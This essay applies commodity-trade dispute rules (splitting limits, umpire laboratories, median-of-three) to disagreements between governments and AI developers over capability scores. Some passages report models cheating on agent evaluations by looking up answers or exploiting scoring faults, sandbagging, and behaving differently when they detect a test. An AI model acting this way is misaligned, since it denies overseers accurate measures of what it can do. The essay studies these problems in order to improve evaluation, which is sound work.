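Suppose an operator and an inspector each use the neutron method to measure 200 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. For one can, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 1.6%, or about 32 grams. If all the error were random, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of only 0.45 kg. But if each side's systematic error stays the same from can to can, the standard deviation is about 2.9 kg. An inspector who questioned only differences of more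 than three standard deviations would then accept a difference of 8.6 kg, which is more than the 8 kg of plutonium that inspectors treat as potentially enough for one bomb.

More tests of the same kind would barely reduce this figure, but a more accurate method would reduce it. Inspectors therefore also take small samples and send them for chemical analysis to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to other laboratories it has certified. These laboratories serve the inspectors, so they are not umpires in the traders' sense.

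For more than thirty years, the IAEA has kept its inspectors' results alongside the declared values. Its analysts use these pairs to estimate the random and systematic errors of each method. Specialists from laboratories, national authorities and nuclear facilities then review the estimates and agree on target values. Facility operators therefore have a say in what counts as a normal error. However, the target values are goals rather than legal limits, and an inspector need not accept a declaration that meets them.

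## Why do government and developer measurements of AI capability differ?

A government and an AI developer can test the same model and get different results because they choose different tasks, prompts, computing budgets and safeguard settings. Unlike the copper content of a sealed sample, a model's performance depends partly on how the tester runs it. The choice of tasks can completely change a model's ranking, while chance usually explains only small gaps in scores.

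### Who tests AI models in late 2026

In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told several agencies to create a classified benchmarking process to test AI models' cyber abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

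Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. But the government also has stronger powers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by putting export controls on them. It then worked with the company on security before making them available again.

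The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised the framework for voluntary reviews. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

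The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes more of its testing public. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), but CAISI published one on a Chinese model in July.

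Private auditors will soon join these government testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 to "monitor model safety", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company will hire its own auditor, whereas a buyer and seller of copper both have to accept the umpire.

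Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release. By contrast, the European Union's 2024 AI Act gives the AI Office legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, decides whether to accept the argument.

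None of these arrangements appears to include a public procedure for resolving conflicting test results. The American order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but gives developers no right they could enforce in court. The unpublished framework may provide for a retest, but outsiders cannot check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. A developer that cannot see the test tasks may also be unable to find out why its own results differ.

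### Two scores on the same questions

Testers can agree closely when they use the same simple test. Epoch AI, a research group, compared its own scores for eight models with the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The scores and differences below are in percentage points. Mistral did not publish a score for its model, so Epoch used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed.

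| Model | Developer | Epoch | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

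Epoch found no statistically significant difference for any model. The developers' scores were higher in six of the eight pairs, but the average difference was 0.7 points. With these standard errors, chance could easily produce an average that large, so there is no clear sign that developers inflated their scores.

GPQA Diamond leaves testers few choices, because each question has one correct letter and the model needs no tools. The testers' agreement does not prove that the scores are right. The questions have been public since 2023, and a model may have seen them in training. Both testers would then report the same inflated score, just as several feed laboratories could agree on a protein result that melamine had raised.

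### What NIST recommends on uncertainty

To judge a gap between two scores, testers need to know how much the scores vary by chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers might have asked.

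Suppose a test has 200 questions. A model always gets 140 right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. A single run estimates that figure with a standard error of 1.6 points, because only the 40 uncertain questions vary from run to run. The same run estimates generalized accuracy with a standard error of 2.8 points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Averaging ten runs cuts the first error to 0.5 points but the second only to 2.4. The copper trade has the same problem, since repeated assays of one sample do not reduce the sampling error.

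If a government and a developer each ran this test once on the same questions, chance alone should make their scores differ by less than 4.4 points 95% of the time. If each chose its own 200 questions from the same large pool, the figure would be 7.8 points.

Testers often use a simpler formula, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, explains that this formula is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Epoch's comparison probably overstates it too, because its standard errors are close to what sampling 198 questions would produce, even though the developers used the same test. Smaller standard errors might have made some of the gaps statistically significant, but the gaps would still be small.

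Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It usually gives more precise estimates of generalized accuracy, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency across attempts at the same question. For example, a group of AI models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. The AI models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions, so two testers should expect closer agreement on those questions.

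These methods describe the uncertainty in one tester's results. They do not measure reproducibility between testers who use different prompts, software or budgets, which is what a government and a developer would need to know in a dispute.

### How the choice of tasks changed DeepSeek's ranking

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

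CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. The table gives CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in percent. CAISI pointed out that DeepSeek's report did not include the first three tests and that DeepSeek's model did worse on them.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 63 | 46 |
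| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber challenges) | 46 | 32 |
| **Average of these three** | **56** | **41** |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 |
| **Average of these six** | **87** | **88** |

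DeepSeek's model is 16 points behind on the first three tests, and the models are about equal on the last six. CAISI ran all nine tests itself, so this difference comes from the tasks and not from two laboratories using different methods.

One possible reason is that DeepSeek's model was trained on some of the public questions, or close copies of them. Nobody outside CAISI should have seen PortBench, and only a few organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions. But these two tests also require different skills from those needed in a mathematics contest, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from training on the questions.

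CAISI calculated a single score for each model using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Opus 4.6 scored 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and cyber. A tester who gave mathematics more weight would have found a smaller gap.

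CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But a developer cannot inspect a private test for mistakes. CAISI is also not neutral between American and Chinese companies. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of AI testing.

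A similar disagreement followed the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. PortBench is a private test, but that does not fully explain the disagreement, because GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, with 75% against 87%. Z.ai's claim was for models using similar numbers of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so its comparison was not quite the same as CAISI's.

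Z.ai published no results for cyber ability, the subject of the June order, so there is no developer's figure to compare with CAISI's.

### Versions of a model and its safeguards

Two testers may be testing different versions of a model under the same name. Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, but this can make it less capable. CAISI ran a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its users. CAISI used its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results. Faulty software or wrong settings can also make a model perform worse, and a tester may not notice this from the average score.

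Safeguards can lower a score because a model that refuses a task does not complete it. For its capability tests, CAISI ran three American models (GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview) without their system-level safeguards. These safeguards are controls outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Someone testing the publicly available versions would probably have found lower scores for the American models.

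A test without safeguards better shows what a thief could do with a stolen model, while a test with them better shows what an ordinary customer could do. But CAISI left on the safeguards that developers had trained into the models, so even its capability results may be too low. If a developer tests the public version of a model and a government tests one without filters, their scores could differ widely even if neither has made a mistake.

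### Prompts and computing budgets

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training used to bring out what an AI model can do. Even a short prompt can change the score. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on the PUMaC test with the prompt, so it would have scored roughly 86% to 91% without it, a drop larger than the standard error of 1.4 points. Some of the difference may come from grading, because the prompt makes the final answer easier to find.

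The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro 500,000 tokens (by a weighted count) on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench and the cyber challenges. It notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, token budgets and the software that lets a model use tools. Such a consistent difference is a bias, like that of a laboratory that always reports too little copper, and repeating the test would not remove it.

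A developer usually knows better than a government how to get good results from its own model, so it may measure a higher capability if it tries to. A company has a reason to try when it is advertising the model, but not when it wants the model to stay below a threshold. A copper seller, by contrast, always gains from a high assay.

Testers can also overstate a model's ability by adjusting their prompts until it does well on a particular set of questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends using typically 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust the prompts and settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. The guidance does not fully cover tests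 in which a model uses tools over many steps, which include many cyber tests.

### Grading and cheating

Two testers can calculate different scores from the same answers. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task, and the testers give it five attempts at each. It will score about 30% if they average the attempts, but about 83% if they count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI averaged ARC-AGI-2 scores across tasks, which differs from the test's official method.

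Open-ended answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice ones. Testers often use another AI model to grade them, and two graders may disagree about a partly correct answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking a sample of the grades against human judgements.

Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers or exploiting faults in the scoring. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched CAISI's records for attempts that succeeded this way. They found that cheating accounted for at least the following shares of attempts: 4.8% on one internal cyber test, 0.3% on another and 0.2% on SWE-Bench Verified. On the first test, a tester who counted these successes would report a score about five percentage points higher than one who disqualified them. The true figures may be higher because the search could have missed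 some cases.

The international guidance advises testers to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. CAISI did this with both Chinese models by reproducing the developers' results on GPQA Diamond. The check can reveal a faulty set-up, but it also makes the two measurements less independent. If a tester looks for mistakes only when the scores disagree, the tester's score will tend to move towards the developer's, even if the developer is wrong. Copper traders avoid this by exchanging their assays simultaneously. The NSA could also check its set-up on a public test, but it cannot compare results on its classified tests unless it lets developers run them.

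## Could a splitting limit and an umpire settle capability disputes?

A government and an AI developer could use a splitting limit to tell whether their scores differ by more than competent testers' scores normally would, and an umpire could settle the dispute if they do. Averaging the two scores is the weak part of the idea, because rules about AI capability usually depend on which side of a threshold a model falls, and the average retains half of any error in one side's score. The two sides would do better to use the limit to decide when to investigate, and to call an umpire only for disagreements the investigation cannot settle.

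Published proposals cover several parts of such a procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies have a chance to correct factual errors in an auditor's draft findings. Any remaining disagreement would go to a process such as arbitration, without much delay to the audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, describes outside assessors repeating a developer's tests when a result is close to a threshold. The splitting limit, the formula for combining scores and the timetable below are inferences from the commodity trade, and nobody appears to have tried them on an AI model.

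### The strongest version of the procedure

| Part of the procedure | Commodity counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model version | The lot and its sealed samples | Copies are identical, and testing does not use them up |
| Agreed test protocol | The assay method named in the contract | Too strict a protocol can hide what a model can do |
| Reserved set of unseen tasks | The sealed reserve portion | A task loses its value once the developer has seen it |
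| Sealed, simultaneous reports | The exchange of assays | Each side can also hand over a full record of every attempt |
| Tolerance from trials among several evaluators | A splitting limit based on reproducibility | Nobody has yet run suitable trials |
| Named third evaluator with a deadline | The umpire laboratory | Few organisations have the skills and the access |
| Median of the three scores | The middle-of-three rule | The score triggers a yes-or-no decision instead of a payment |

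To freeze the model, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The two sides would also have to specify which safeguards are on. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit finding should lapse when the model, its safety settings or the way it reaches users changes materially. A settled score should lapse under the same conditions.

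The protocol should fix the grading criteria but allow more freedom over prompts. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends grading outputs by the same criteria every time, but allows prompts and settings to differ when testers want to measure a model's best performance. A developer and a government could therefore agree on the tasks, the grader, the tools and a maximum computing budget, then each try to get the best score it can under those conditions. Each would practise on a separate set of tasks.

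The reserved tasks need more protection than a packet of concentrate. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data among the tasks, so that auditors can later check whether a model has trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' results are hard to trust if the evaluators have no privacy from the developer. A government that ran its reserved tasks on the developer's ordinary servers would give the developer access to them.

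To exchange results, each side could send the other a fingerprint of its results file, then release the file once both fingerprints have arrived. Neither side could change its score after seeing the other's. The file should contain every attempt on every task, so a party cannot run the test several times and report the most convenient score.

There would be little time to settle a dispute. Under the June 2026 executive order in the Federal Register, the government would have access for up to 30 days, whereas copper traders may take 135 days to settle a parcel. A workable timetable might give both sides 12 days to test, nine to investigate any disagreement and nine for the umpire, if the umpire had its equipment ready beforehand.

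### Finding the right tolerance

The nearest thing to a splitting limit in AI testing is a flag that warns when two organisations' scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public database of about 100,000 test results that uses this flag. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 exceeded the 5% limit. Such comparisons are rare, because 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests had a score from only one party.

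The flag uses the same width for every test and ignores sampling error, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. If 5% means five percentage points, two sound evaluators testing the same model could easily trigger the flag by chance. With 200 tasks each, drawn from a pool of which the model solves about half, they would do so nearly a third of the time. With 5,000 tasks each, they would almost never do so, but the flag would also miss a real difference of four points.

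Sampling error is only part of the variation between evaluators. *AgentCompass* (2026) ran many models through one common testing system. Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on a search test, and a version of GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official result on a software test. The differences may come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions.

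*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliably 22 such tests rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability for the underlying models by at most 0.097. These figures describe rankings of many models, not one model's distance from a threshold, but they suggest that a tolerance calculated only from the number of tasks would be far too narrow for two evaluators using different scaffolds.

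The commodity trades would solve this with a trial in which many laboratories test the same materials. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest AI equivalent. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, starting from the same settings, and then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token budget brought almost no extra successes. On one set of tasks, one prompt change lowered one model's average score from 67.5% to 62.0%, and another lowered the other model's from 56.5% to 50.8%. However, a statistical analysis of both sets together found no significant effect from prompts.

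The exercise compared settings, so it does not provide a tolerance. To set one, the institutes would have to follow the same protocol, make their own choices where it allows them, and compare their scores on several models. They would need to repeat the trial as models and scaffolds change, whereas a copper laboratory can use the same reproducibility figure for years.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule takes effect when a model can solve 50% of a certain kind of cyber task. The developer and the government each test the frozen model on 200 separate tasks, with one attempt at each. The model solves 46% of the tasks in the developer's test and 54% in the government's.

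Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.0 points. The 95% limit is 1.96 times that, or 9.8 points. The gap of 8 points is within the limit, so the two sides average their scores, which gives exactly 50%. Whether a rule covers the model then depends on whether it applies at 50% or only above 50%. One more success or failure in either test would have moved the average a quarter of a point above or below 50%. The average has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the true success rate could easily be 46% or 54%.

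The limit shrinks if both sides use the same 200 tasks, because neither can then draw an easier set. How much it shrinks depends on how consistently the model passes or fails each task. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Miller's formulas give the following limits for the 200-task example.

| Tasks | Attempts at each task | 95% limit (points) | Gap of 8 points | Standard error of the average (points) |
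|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 9.8 | Average | 2.5 |
| Separate | 10 | 6.2 | Investigate | 1.6 |
| Same | 1 | 8.0 | Right at the limit | 2.9 |
| Same | 10 | 2.5 | Investigate | 2.1 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern when comparing different models on a 164-question coding test. Comparing the models question by question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and also averaging repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

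If both sides use the same tasks and make ten attempts at each, an 8-point gap almost certainly means that they ran or graded the test differently. The last column shows the drawback of sharing tasks. If the shared set is unusually easy, both scores will be too high, just as an unrepresentative sample misleads both assayers. The parties could use a shared set to check each other's methods, and the umpire could use fresh tasks.

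Tasks often come in related groups, such as several flaws in the same program, which widens these limits because 200 related tasks provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. In one reading test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. The limits also assume that evaluators differ only by chance. If trials showed that competent evaluators' scores vary by a further 3 points (one standard deviation), the limit for shared tasks and ten attempts would rise from 2.5 points to 8.7, and the parties would again average 46% and 54%.

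### Averaging a yes-or-no decision

Traders can settle a price by averaging two results, but a government must either apply a rule or not, so if the average falls near the threshold, the parties will still argue over very small differences. United States customs law already limits the acceptance of private results for ores when they would change the rate of duty.

One reply is to separate the measurement from the decision, as ASTM does for fuels. The two sides would use the splitting limit only to check that their measurements agree, and the government would state in the rule how much risk of error it accepts. Suppose it wants no more than a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is exactly 50%. With one attempt at each of 400 separate tasks, it would clear a model only if the average were below 45.9%. The model in the example, at 50%, would be well above that cutoff, so the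 two sides would have no reason to argue about "at" or "above".

This caution would deny clearance to some models that are really below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 46% would fail to get clearance about half the time. With ten attempts at each task, the line moves up to 47.4% and the same model would fail only about 19% of the time, which would give the developer a reason to pay for more testing.

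A government could also make the consequences gradual, as smelters do with charges for arsenic. For example, a model between 45% and 50% might need closer monitoring, and a model above 50% might need stronger protection against theft. Small errors would then matter less, although the government would still need a fixed line wherever it has to permit or forbid a release.

If the gap exceeds the limit and a third evaluator tests the model, the median is the best of the trade formulas to use, because it always falls on the same side of the threshold as most of the scores. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the developer finds 40%, the government 52% and the umpire 49%. The median is 49%, which is below the threshold, as are two of the three scores. The closest-pair rule and the formula in most concentrate contracts would both give 50.5%, which is above it.

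When the two parties' results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the umpire's result alone determines which side the median falls on. The umpire should therefore run a larger test than either party. With 200 fresh tasks and ten attempts at each, the umpire would place a model with a true success rate of 48% above the threshold about 19% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen about 2% of the time.

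### Weak elicitation and the higher score

An assay can be wrong in either direction, but a poorly run AI test usually gives too low a score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how the tester elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. The paper also cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, in which better elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than a newer version of the model did.

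So if the government finds 54% with good tools and the developer finds 46% with poor ones, the 46% is weak evidence of what the model can do. Averaging the two results would discard half of the extra capability the government's testers found. It would also reward weak testing by a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold, because each point it failed to elicit would lower the settled score by half a point, just as a copper buyer can lower the settled assay by understating its own.

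Taking the higher score instead of the average would favor scores that chance has pushed up. In the example, a model with a true rate of 46% would reach 50% in at least one of the two tests about a quarter of the time, but the average would reach 50% only about 6% of the time. Scores can also be too high because a model cheated or had seen the tasks in training. The higher score should be used only if the two sides have ruled out these errors and repeated the test often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

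The parties can also check how well each evaluator elicits capabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has a capability, then tests for it and doesn't find it. If the method finds the capability in only 30% of models that have it, and never in models that lack it, the chance that this model has it is still 41%. If the method finds it in 95% of models that have it, the chance falls to 5%.

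Chemists using the FDA's method add a trace of melamine for the same purpose. An evaluator that could not get the expected score from the reference model would have to improve its method before its result counted. Unlike melamine, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so success with the reference model could overstate the evaluator's ability.

### Errors that all three evaluators share

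Three evaluators who use the same tasks, grader and software can agree closely and all be wrong. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. For a model that failed 54% of its tasks, that would be between 7% and 22% of the whole test. The models could still have solved those tasks by other routes, so the loss in score was probably smaller. But an umpire using the same software would have met the same faults.

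Grading can go wrong in the same way. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied different graders to the same 2,160 recorded attempts at a test. An AI judge gave the same verdict as the test's own scoring on only 56.2% of them, although it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an attempt twice. That consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were right. If a protocol named that judge as its only grader, three evaluators using it would probably all make the same mistakes.

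The umpire should therefore partly depart from the protocol. It could use the agreed method on most of the reserved tasks, test the rest with its own software, and have people grade a random sample of the attempts. The second set of results would not enter the median, but a large difference between the two sets would be a reason to suspend the settlement. Under English contract law, a certificate from a better but unagreed test may not bind the parties, so the protocol would have to allow these departures in advance.

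None of these checks would reliably expose a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, because every evaluator would see the same low score. Brundage and colleagues want auditors and companies to look for sandbagging together, which requires more access than running a list of tasks.

### People outside the dispute

The copper traders' preference for a quick and final figure is much harder to defend in capability disputes. A wrong figure costs one of the traders money, a risk both accepted. But if a government and a developer wrongly agree that a model is below a cyber threshold, the victims may be hospitals or water companies that had no part in the agreement.

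The government is supposed to represent these people, but it may also want the model for its own use or want its country's companies to succeed. The Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours limited government, criticises the White House's framework for being invite-only, with undisclosed tests and unpublished results. An umpire would not solve this problem if its work were secret too. The parties could publish the protocol, the umpire's name, the size of the gap and the outcome without revealing any dangerous tasks.

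Capability testing should also drop two trade practices. Near a safety threshold, a government and a developer should not be free to average results that differ by more than the limit, as copper traders can. They also should not be bound by a result that good evidence later shows was wrong, as the fuel buyer was in the *Septo* case. The developer would lose some certainty, but a mistaken figure about a model can keep causing harm for as long as people use the model.

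### Who could be the umpire?

An umpire needs the skill to elicit a model's best performance, permission to see the tasks, access to the model, and independence from both sides. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, offers nine criteria for deciding who should develop AI tests, and treats conflicts of interest as a central problem when companies assess their own models. Each candidate for umpire has a serious weakness in at least one of the four requirements above.

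CAISI has the experience to act as umpire and already has access to several developers' models. But it belongs to the same government as the NSA, which decides what counts as a covered model, so a developer might not regard it as neutral. It could still correct a technical mistake, much as a second Customs laboratory has done.

A foreign government's institute would be more independent. UK AISI argues that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to test with national-security information, and the joint exercise showed that institutes from different countries can run a common set-up. But the NSA would have to share classified tasks with another state, and a developer would have to share an unreleased model.

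Private companies could do the work under contract. Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government define the risks and interpret the results, while outside evaluators build and run the tests. Scale would clearly benefit from this arrangement, and it works for both CAISI and the leading developers. Under an earlier agreement with CAISI's predecessor, developers could test their models with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the government. An umpire, by contrast, would have to report every result to both sides.

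Non-profit evaluators may have fewer commercial ties but still depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for such organisations, recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit and that no single client provide a material part of an auditor's income. They also propose accreditation and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", whose standards would need final government approval. They concede that the limit on income from one client, usually 10% or 15% in other industries, may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers.

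These weaknesses suggest that both sides should approve a short list of evaluators in advance and use them in rotation, as in the Los Gatos lead contract. For classified tests, the list would include only organisations with cleared staff and secure computers. The developer may also be unable to run these tests itself, since companies may lack the data or expertise for classified areas, according to the Frontier Model Forum. It could then appoint a cleared evaluator to produce a score on its behalf, as a small mine hires a commercial laboratory. Without this second score, there would be nothing to compare the first with.

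### Alternatives to averaging

| Approach | Outcome for scores of 46% and 54% | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average within the limit | 50% | Keeps half of any mistake |
| Diagnose the cause first | Corrected scores | The cause may remain unclear |
| Joint retest | A new score on shared tasks | Both sides may share an error |
| Take the higher valid score | 54% | Chance and cheating push scores up |
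| Government result stands unless rebutted | 54% | The developer may lack the evidence to rebut it |

Disputed results are easier to diagnose in AI testing than in assaying, because an evaluator can keep a complete record of each attempt and grade it again, whereas an assayer dissolves the sample. Regrading can explain large differences between results. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 software repositories for testing and training agents and found 37 cases in which two sets of code could report different values for the same output or event. The choice of reporting rule alone changed success rates by up to 24.6 points.

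Suppose each side in the example regrades the other's records. If the government's grader gives the developer's attempts 50% instead of 46%, grading accounts for four of the eight points. The two sides can then look for the other four in prompts, tools and computing budgets, but only if they have kept those details. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 pairs of models and tests for which both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders about 17% of them.

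A joint retest is the natural next step when the records do not explain the gap. Both sides would watch the same run on fresh tasks. Similarly, under the ISO standard for fuels, both laboratories test again before anyone calls in a third. The Frontier Model Forum warns that replication is expensive, may expose a company's secrets and can never remove all the randomness in a model's answers. A retest is therefore easiest to justify near a threshold, where the result could change the decision.

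Letting the government's result stand is the simplest approach and the closest to customs law. It protects the public during a dispute, but a developer that cannot see the tasks or records has almost no way to prove a mistake. The approach would be fairer as a temporary rule than as the whole procedure. In the example, the model would count as above the threshold from the day of the exchange. The two sides would compare records, retest if necessary, and call in the umpire if they still disagreed. If the umpire missed its deadline, the government's 54% would stand until the umpire reported.
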